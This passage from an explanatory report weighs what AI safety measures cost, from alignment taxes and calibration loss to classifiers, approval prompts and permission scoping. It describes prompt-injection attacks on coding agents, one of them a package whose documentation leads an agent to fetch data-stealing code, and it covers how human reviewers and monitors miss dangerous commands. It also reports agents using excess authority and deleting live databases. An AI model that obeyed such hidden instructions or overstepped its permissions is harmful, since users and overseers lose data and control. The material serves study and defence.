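The capability and compute given up to make a model safer are called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Wiktionary traces the term "alignment tax" to a 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky. Researchers now usually define the tax by comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training.

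In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from the expense of developing the safety training and the delay before release. He guesses that making GPT-3 safer and more helpful cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 itself. The work took about nine months the first time, and repeating it later would have taken about three. A developer can spread such costs over all its customers, but lost performance affects every task. Leike argues that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax could drive away many customers.

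Leike also proposes measuring lost performance by the extra compute a safer model needs to do as well as before, an amount that converts easily into money. If the model has to attempt every task twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, though 30% fits the definition better because the model would have made the first attempt anyway. Most measurements use benchmark scores instead.

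### Early taxes and bonuses

In the first measurements, making a model safer sometimes improved its performance. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, placed 14 sample conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant before each request. On two coding tests, this made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the conversations slightly lowered scores at every size, but the formatting of the questions had a much larger effect. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

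OpenAI used a more intensive method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for InstructGPT, its retrained version of GPT-3. People ranked the model's answers, and OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the main model to score well with the second. This lowered scores on some public tests, including question answering and translation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI tried to reverse the drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training. According to Leike, this recovered most of the lost performance but not all of it.

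In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, human evaluators saw little sign of lost performance, preferring the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. This is weak evidence about safety training alone, because RLHF also taught the model to follow instructions, and the people ranking its answers put helpfulness first when it conflicted with avoiding harm.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues made the first comprehensive study of how much capability models lose through RLHF, plotting gains in alignment against losses on other tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that they found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tested, averaging the model's parameters from before and after RLHF worked best, though a small loss remained.

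### Larger losses in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and safety training can badly damage this ability. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) tested three open models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its own R1. All three started from the same Qwen model, and learning to reason had made them less safe. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of 1,000 harmful questions, compared with 60.4% for s1.1.

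Huang and colleagues then trained each model with five passes over 1,000 safety examples. They used two data sets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long chains of thought. The table gives accuracy on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions.

| Model | Safety data | Accuracy before and after | Harmful answers before and after |
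|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.6% → 35.4% | 60.4% → 0.8% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.6% → 51.5% | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 55.6% → 40.4% | 50.7% → 6.3% |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 55.6% → 54.6% | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.5% → 34.9% | 29.5% → 1.2% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.5% → 41.4% | 29.5% → 30.5% |

Safety training with DirectRefusal made every model much safer but lowered accuracy by 15 to 23 points. Averaged over GPQA and two mathematics tests, the score of s1.1, a Qwen model trained to reason, fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Qwen scored 40.8% before the reasoning training, so the safety training removed more accuracy than the reasoning training had added.

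SafeChain reduced accuracy less than DirectRefusal did, but it also removed fewer harmful answers. On s1.1, it removed about 4.2 points of harmful answers for each point of GPQA accuracy lost, compared with about 2.6 for DirectRefusal. LIMO lost eight points with SafeChain and became no safer. The DeepSeek model lost only one point, which is two questions out of 198 and could easily be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have lost so little because SafeChain's examples came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled its own way of reasoning.

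The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the cost was in lost accuracy.

These figures probably overstate what customers of a commercial model lose. Huang and colleagues trained the models only on safety examples, with no reasoning problems to help maintain their skills. DeepSeek reported that it continued to refine R1's reasoning while making the model safer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several newer remedies, such as writing safety examples that include good reasoning, or freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning.

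### Lost calibration

A model's calibration can get worse even if its accuracy stays the same. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident in its answers, about 80% of them are right. Calibration affects how much autonomy is safe, because a company may want its agent to go ahead when it is confident and refer the decision to a person when it isn't.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025; appeared at the ACL computational linguistics conference in 2026) compared seven open models before and after post-training, which is everything a developer does to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. It measured calibration by grouping answers by confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, so a score of zero means perfect calibration.

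On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, accuracy changed by between −2.6 and +3.0 points. Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose in every model, from at most 0.07 to between 0.33 and 0.66. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 47.8%, while its calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.48. If all of that error was overconfidence, the model was about 96% confident on average but right less than half the time. An agent this overconfident would rarely ask for help, even when it was wrong.

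Averaging the parameters from before and after post-training recovered much of the loss without new training. For the two largest Gemma models, the best mixtures also scored over four points higher in accuracy than the post-trained versions. A mixture of Llama-3.1-8B with 70% of the weight on the post-trained version scored 33.0% on GPQA, compared with 31.5% for the raw model and 29.1% for the post-trained one. It cut the calibration error from 0.320 to 0.065.

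But the repair may undo some of the safety training. Toxic output increased as the raw model's share of the mixture grew, and Hu and colleagues advise thorough safety tests before deploying such a model. The method also requires access to the parameters, which customers of closed models don't have. Because post-training covers much more than safety, the study can't show how much of the lost calibration comes from safety training.

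### Why the capability goal should come first

Companies often fine-tune, or further train, an open model on examples of their own work. This can weaken the model's safety training even when the examples are harmless. The damage is hard to measure, and Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up produced surprisingly different safety scores.

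*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing a capability goal first, such as the best accuracy a model can reach on a task, and measuring safety in the version that meets it, which is the version a company would normally deploy. Without such a goal, the result can depend on when the researcher stops training. In the paper's experiments, safety generally worsened during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved, while accuracy kept rising. A researcher who stopped early would therefore overestimate the danger of fine-tuning.

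They fine-tuned four small models on four tasks with checkable answers, then asked each one 1,840 unsafe questions. They compared LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, with SafeLoRA, which adjusts LoRA's changes afterwards to preserve the model's earlier safety training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
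|---|---|---|
| LoRA, most accurate version | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest version | 49.7% | 2.5% |

The most accurate SafeLoRA version more than halves the rate of harmful answers and lowers accuracy by less than one point. The safest version lowers accuracy by another 18 points but reduces the rate of harmful answers by only a further 0.7 points. SafeLoRA's loss of accuracy on this task is therefore negligible or severe, depending on which version a study reports.

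Results for one task or model are also a poor guide to results for others. On science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same Llama model was less accurate than the LoRA version and gave more harmful answers. On the mathematics problems, Qwen-3-4B became safer with SafeLoRA and gained about six points of accuracy.

Some apparent differences in safety were differences in coherence. After fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3-4B answered many safety questions with a single letter, which the automatic judge often marked as harmful. The judge marked 48.7% of answers as harmful with LoRA and 4.5% with the safest SafeLoRA version. SafeLoRA also made the answers more coherent, which probably explains some of that drop.

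### A geometric account of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a theory of why making a model safer reduces its performance more on some tasks than on others. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and each capability to its own.

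Safety training moves the points a limited distance *B*, because developers penalize large departures from the original model. The safety gain *S* is how far the points move in the safety direction, and the capability change *C* is how far they move in the capability direction. The trade-off between *S* and *C* depends on the angle α between the two directions.

At 90°, the points can move the full distance towards safety without affecting capability. At 120°, moving straight towards safety lowers capability by half as much as it raises safety. But the developer can choose a slightly different path that leaves capability unchanged and still get 87% of the maximum safety gain. At 180°, each unit of safety costs a unit of capability. In general, the largest possible safety gain for a given capability change is

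*S* = *C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − *C*²)

Young defines the tax rate τ as cos² α when there is one capability. The safety available without reducing capability is then *B*√(1 − τ).

This definition has a weakness, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The tax rate is 25% at both 120° and 60°, but at 60° a move towards safety improves capability. When the two directions coincide, the rate is 100% and the formula gives *S* = *C*, so safety and capability rise together, although Young describes a 100% rate as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss. A high rate shows that safety and a capability are closely linked, but not whether improving safety lowers or raises that capability.

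Young then divides the tax rate into a part that shrinks as models grow and a part that doesn't. The shrinking part arises because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so even the directions for unrelated concepts can't all be at right angles. If the directions are arranged at random, each unrelated capability adds 1/*d* to the tax rate on average, where *d* is the number of dimensions. With 100 such capabilities, that comes to 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 1.2% in one with 8,192. This part stops shrinking if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the number of dimensions.

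The permanent part arises because some useful and harmful tasks rely on the same abilities. Persuasive writing and manipulation both depend on understanding what a reader believes and feels, so a larger model may be no better at separating them. Young suggests that the same is true of advanced chemistry and knowledge of how to make dangerous compounds.

Young reports no new experiments but shows that the theory is consistent with several earlier findings. One training method that avoids changing the capability directions lost less than 1% on most benchmarks, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. Another method changes only eight of 4,096 dimensions. The theory predicts a loss of about 0.2% for it, and the measured loss was within 1%. Young concedes that any theory with an adjustable angle would fit such results. Young also cites Huang and colleagues as evidence that reasoning suffers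 more than other capabilities, but their main results can't support that comparison because they cover only reasoning tests.

Young makes two predictions that could prove the theory wrong, but does not test them. First, a developer should be able to measure the angles before safety training and forecast which capabilities will decline. Second, as models in a family get larger, the performance lost on each task should either keep shrinking or level off.

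Results on model size are mixed. Askell and colleagues found that the loss on coding became a gain in larger models, while the loss on Lambada hardly depended on size. Hu and colleagues found that the two smallest Gemma models gained accuracy on MMLU-Pro after post-training and the two largest lost some. None of these experiments measured the angles, so they don't test the theory directly.

### Safeguards that run with the model

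Some safeguards don't change the model's skills but use extra computing on every request. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate programs that screen conversations with its Claude models and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

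*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs much less computing. A simple probe reads the internal activity that Claude already produces and passes suspicious conversations, about 5.5% of the total, to a classifier that needs more computing. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computing at roughly 1% and the refusal rate at 0.05%.

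Compared on equal terms, the new version probably reduces refusals by less than the 87% Anthropic reports. When Cunningham and colleagues evaluated their own implementation of the older design, it refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the new version's rate is only about a third lower.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses per million attack attempts |
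|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads requests and replies together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one when needed | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, classifier when needed | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The new version uses far less compute than the older design and appears to protect better. The evidence for better protection is weaker than the evidence for lower compute use, because testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the older design's rate. The new version refuses slightly more often than the intermediate designs did, which Anthropic accepted in exchange for a large reduction in compute.

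If a company's AI computing cost $1 million a year without the classifiers, the first version would have added $237,000 and the new one would add about $10,000. Better engineering cut the added cost more than twentyfold in about a year, so an old measurement can be a poor guide to the present cost. But the classifiers target weapons-related requests, so they would do little to stop the example company's agent from deleting its backups.

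A developer may also have to give up some capability or use more compute to keep a model's reasoning readable. A second model can check the chain of thought for signs of cheating or deception, as long as the first model writes down the relevant reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well this works. In almost every setting, a monitor given the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and answers. Longer reasoning also made models easier to monitor.

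Larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models with up to a hundredfold difference in initial training compute and compared them at equal capability. It found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but would use more compute per answer.

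OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both this extra computing and a small loss of capability, which arises because the same computing would have improved the large model more. It gives no single figure for either. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance, and it didn't count the longer wait for an answer.

An option that takes less compute is to ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and monitor its reasoning as it replies. Follow-up questions improved monitoring in early tests, and a developer can save them for cases that need a closer look. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of OpenAI's test data and the code for its main measure, which should help other developers estimate the tax for their own models.

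### Why the costs don't add up to one figure

| Source | Cost measured | Baseline | Result | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Coding ability with sample conversations in the prompt | Same model without them | Loss in small models, gain in the two largest | Share of problems solved |
| Huang and colleagues | Reasoning ability after safety training | Same reasoning model before it | 1 to 23 points lost on GPQA | Percentage points of accuracy |
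| Hu and colleagues | Calibration after all post-training | Raw model | Error rises from at most 0.07 to 0.33–0.66 | Gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0 to 1 |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Task accuracy with SafeLoRA | Same model with LoRA | From 19 points lost to 6 gained | Percentage points of accuracy |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Computing for the first classifiers | Model without classifiers | 23.7% more | Share of running cost |
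| Anthropic | Computing for the new classifiers | Model without classifiers | About 1% more | Share of running cost |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Refusals by the new classifiers | No refusals by classifiers | 0.05% | Share of real traffic |
| OpenAI | Keeping reasoning readable | Larger model that reasons less | No single figure | Computing per answer, or capability |

Lost capability and extra compute are measured in different units, and even two losses in accuracy can't be added when they come from different tests. A company whose agent answers customers may not care about a one-point drop on a school mathematics test, but a one-point drop in the accuracy of those answers could matter a great deal.

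The studies also use different baselines. Hu and colleagues start from a raw model, so their comparison includes the effect of any safety training the developer did. Vishnubhotla and colleagues start from post-trained models, so their figures exclude that effect. Adding the two classifier figures would count both an old system and its replacement.

The measures may also interact when combined. Averaging a model's parameters can improve its accuracy and calibration but make it more toxic, and a classifier added to block the toxic answers would itself reduce capability or require more compute. No study in the table applied all of these measures to one model.

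Leike's unit, the extra compute a model needs to recover what it lost, would put some of the table's rows on a common scale. None of the safety-training studies in the table reports that figure. The unit would also be hard to apply to calibration, because a model that makes several attempts at a question may be just as overconfident about the best one.

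## What do permission limits and approval prompts cost in use?

Safety training reduces a model's accuracy or uses computing power, while a permission limit mostly adds delay, because an agent that needs approval stops until somebody answers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how often this happens with 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval, but only three did when an automated reviewer answered instead.

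Answering a prompt takes little time. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about eight seconds to approve or refuse each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant. At that speed, one person could approve all 1,000 of the example company's daily agent actions in 2.2 hours, which would cost about $80,000 a year at $100 an hour. The company forgoes $3 million a year when it moves from full autonomy to full review, so nearly all of that loss would have to come from the agent waiting.

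A single approval prompt at night could stop an agent until someone answers it in the morning. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. with Claude Code's automated check switched on. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes.

### What people catch

In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked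 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped few more dangerous commands than the check alone. The testers refused only six that the check allowed, so the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that kept the prompts as a second line of defence would still have every interruption and would stop about six more dangerous commands in a thousand.

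The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains the decline, but even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so asking less often would solve only part of the problem.

A restriction this weak can leave a company worse off than having no agent. The example company's figures assume that full review prevents 95% of ruinous failures. If reviewers caught only 13.6%, the annual chance of ruin would be 0.86% instead of 0.05%. At a discount rate of 8%, the company would be worth about $237 million, compared with $250 million without an agent. Reviewers would have to catch more than 60% of ruinous failures for full review to be better than having no agent. The assumptions about the gate hold up better. If it caught 89%, the annual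 chance of ruin would be 0.11% and the company would be worth about $277 million.

The testers had nothing at stake, and a developer whose own database is at risk may check more carefully. The 97% approval rate in real use is up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. It is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

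Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinize plans more closely. That is plausible, but a plan also gives users more to object to, such as a clumsy but harmless approach. A company probably makes better use of a person's attention by asking them to review one plan than fifty commands.

Yan's experiment, which had no company backing, gives a much higher figure for human reviewers. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Eleven of the assistant's actions were necessary, and seven went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions.

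Reviewing requests in the experiment was easier than reviewing shell commands because the prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and two in five requests were out of bounds, which gave people reason to stay alert. People also seem to have judged each action by its likely harm, since 88% let the assistant call the airport unasked but only 21% let it announce the trip publicly. The human catch rate evidently depends heavily on what a prompt contains and how often people see one, so a company should measure its own, perhaps by planting harmless test prompts as Anthropic's vendor did.

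In a second group, a model handled eight of the actions itself and referred the other ten, including all the overreach, to the participant. This group completed 96.9% of the necessary actions and spent 120 seconds on supervision instead of 142. But it blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people better at telling overreach from necessary actions.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Standing rules save attention only if people choose "allow" or "never", but participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach that reached them. Overall, the group blocked only about 40% of the overreach. Yan recruited some of the group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

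### What output gains from fewer prompts

Among Anthropic's Team and Enterprise customers, users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. These are the best available figures for how much approval prompts reduce output, but neither is a causal estimate.

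Users chose whether to turn the check on. Those who did may already have been more productive, or may have had work that suits long unattended runs, with clear tests of success. The ninefold increase is also partly automatic, because removing prompts removes interruptions. If the two figures applied to the same people, a ninefold increase in uninterrupted work came with only a 25% increase in pull requests, not all of which are useful. Perhaps people answered most prompts quickly, or reviewing the finished code became the bottleneck.

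Anthropic scheduled the check to become the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14 but left it opt-in for Enterprise customers for now. Comparing how output changed in the two groups around that date would give a better estimate, because it would remove much of the self-selection if the groups had been on similar trends beforehand. Assigning the mode at random would be better still.

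Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

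These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode causes harm. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of which did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all six harmful ones from each mode, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally safe.

How users choose a mode could also bias the comparison. Vorwerck quotes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll and benefits company, who uses the check for most work but verifies each step by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will involve more serious harm because they involve more dangerous work.

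How much a check adds also depends on the model behind it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to attack coding agents with instructions hidden in content the agents read. Each agent faced each of 72 scenarios ten times.

| Agent | Successful attacks with checks bypassed | With an automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

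The check prevented many attacks on the OpenAI model. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it, so a Claude user would gain little from the check if this were the only threat. The check also costs little, because it uses a few extra tokens per action and Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for them in August.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it ran or paid for all of these tests. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't stay careful. But he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions. He gives the example of a software package whose documentation tells the agent to download model files with a second package, which then steals the user's data. The download command would look like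 an ordinary part of running software tests.

### How users loosen the limits

People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

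Anthropic infers that experienced users have switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. They may also interrupt more often just because they attempt harder tasks. Watching is a good way to catch an agent that has misunderstood its task, but the user may step in too late to stop it from deleting a database. Most interventions seem to be about the quality of the work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 65% said they step in because the agent has misunderstood the task or taken a wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

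Anthropic argues that models could handle more autonomy than people allow them, a gap it calls "deployment overhang". Its evidence includes the length of the longest 0.1% of turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that users' limited trust, as well as the models' limited ability, was holding the agents back. Inside Anthropic, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

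A third comparison uses an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate in a setting without real consequences. Anthropic warns that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent runs. Few companies would leave an agent alone with important work if it failed half the time.

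The overhang may well exist, but these figures can't establish it, because models, users and tasks all changed together. A proper test would give the same model the same tasks under randomly assigned limits, then compare the finished work, the corrections it needed and the harm done. Differences in safety would take much longer to detect than differences in output. An experiment would need about 235,000 sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of serious harm from one session in 10,000 to two. No experiment of practical size could detect a difference in failures as rare as the example company's ruin.

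Many users bypass permission checks without waiting for such evidence. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Others write rules so broad that they have the same effect, such as letting the agent run any Python program. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff doing this, and they say the friction of approval pushes users towards full access.

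A limit protects only the sessions in which people leave it on. If users bypass approval in a quarter of sessions, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, a 13.6% catch rate falls to about 10%. Reviewers who caught 95% of the dangerous commands they saw would stop only 71% overall, fewer than an automated check that catches 89% and nobody turns off. A company that tightens its limits should therefore count how many people bypass them.

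*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. For instance, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a set-up script permits whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how risky letting agents act without asking is, because they don't include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

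Users report similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approve by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, so some people evidently save their attention for the riskier requests.

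Developers who review an agent's code closely don't seem much more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who closely review most or all of an agent's code often approve at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest. Knowing the risks doesn't seem to make developers more careful either. The share who often give such approvals was 70% among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who hadn't, and most of that gap remained after adjusting for how much they used agents.

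Supervision is tiring as well as slow, and a count of hours saved would leave out the fatigue. Half of the developers said that agents had reduced their workload but also that at least five of ten supervision tasks, such as tracking changes across files, were very demanding.

Companies can save employees' attention by requiring their approval only for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agent actions through its public programming interface are irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. If the example company's agent were typical, a person would see about eight requests a day instead of 1,000. The 0.8% figure comes from a model that classified each action separately, without information about how customers' systems used the result, so the true share could be quite different. At Garner Health, which has given Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, a platform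 manager already lets the automated check approve most actions but not messages to other people.

### Narrower permissions

Willison concludes from the weaknesses of automated checks that narrow permissions protect a company even when nobody is paying attention, and wants to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how often permission limits deny an agent access its task needs, using a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. One method gives an agent every permission its department might need. A stricter method adds a small language model that predicts from each task description which of those permissions the task requires. Noyan weighted each permission by its risk and compared both methods with granting every permission.

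Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, tried to make the agent itself more restrained. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 1,500 synthetic tasks, rewarding it for finishing and penalizing it for using more authority than the task required. They then gave the model 400 more tasks, half involving tools that fail or offer tempting shortcuts.

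In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) studied how agents choose between narrow and broad tools. Each of their 544 scenarios offered three of each, and any of the six could do the job. They also trained three small models to prefer the narrow tools.

| Limit | Task success without it | Task success with it | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions set by department (Noyan) | 100% | 98% | Removes 27.9% of weighted exposure |
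| Permissions set by department and task (Noyan) | 100% | 77% | Removes 84.4% of weighted exposure |
| Least-privilege training (Tu and Tu) | 68.9% | 99.3% | Tasks finished with excess authority fall from 4.6% to 0.8% of runs |
| Further training (Tu and Tu) | 94.5% | 98.0% | Needless use of broad tools falls from 45.0% to 38.1% |
| Training Qwen3-8B to prefer narrow tools (Yang and colleagues) | 79.4% on a separate test of tool use | 79.5% | Needless use of broad tools falls from 64.9% to 27.0% |

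No agent carried out the tasks in Noyan's rows, so success there means only that a task has every permission it needs. Moving from department limits to task limits leaves another 21 tasks in 100 short of a permission and removes 78% of the remaining exposure. If each shortfall costs $5 to sort out, task limits add $1.05 per task. They save money overall if the agent's expected damage under department limits is above about $1.34 per task, assuming that damage is proportional to exposure.

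Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a usable system must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they need and keep precision, the share of granted permissions that the tasks need, at 0.90 or above. No configuration met both conditions. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, read the task descriptions, only 11% of tasks lacked a permission they needed, but the model granted more unneeded access.

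Noyan also tested fixed bans on risky combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests, as a backup in case the task predictor fails. In the three departments where the bans had an effect, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure and blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks. Yet 56 of the 57 blocked tasks would never have used both permissions. A ban that took effect only when the agent tried to use the second permission would have allowed those 56 tasks, though Noyan has not yet tested one.

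In Tu and Tu's results, safe success, which means finishing the task without excess authority, rose from 64.4% to 98.5%. About 30 of those 34 points came from finishing more tasks, and fewer than four came from using less authority. The restriction appears to have improved performance, but the model may simply have learned to do this kind of task, and that improvement may have hidden some reduction in performance caused by the restraint. Measuring that reduction would require training a second model on the same tasks without the penalty.

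The result is also the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the other two reached about 86% safe success, compared with 97.6% for the best. The restraint also didn't carry over well to unfamiliar settings. On Yang and colleagues' scenarios, the trained model used needlessly broad tools 45.0% of the time and the untrained model 45.2%. An explicit instruction to prefer narrow tools lowered the rates to 37.9% for the trained model and 41.2% for the untrained one. The further training helped on these scenarios, but Tu and Tu had designed that training with the scenarios in mind.

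Yang and colleagues' own training is better evidence that models can learn restraint with little loss of performance. Their three models kept between 96% and 100% of their earlier scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and tool use. Ordinary safety training did not teach this restraint. It made one Qwen model refuse far more harmful requests, but the model's needless use of broad tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

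Without special training, six of the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested used a broad tool needlessly in more than 30% of scenarios. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even brief failures, such as a lost connection, made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a broad tool in only five scenarios, but it turned to one in 13 after trying one narrow tool and in 35 after trying two. A company could therefore reduce the use of broad tools by making its narrow ones more reliable, which would also get more work done. It could also withhold the broad tools. In these scenarios that would have required no more than a few retries, because the narrow tools were always enough.

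## How likely is a ruinous failure, and what does the record show?

The example company's 1% annual chance of ruin under full autonomy is invented. A real company would have to base its own estimate largely on what agents have done so far. Agents have deleted live databases and broken into other companies' systems, although none of the failures described below ended a business.

### Deleted databases

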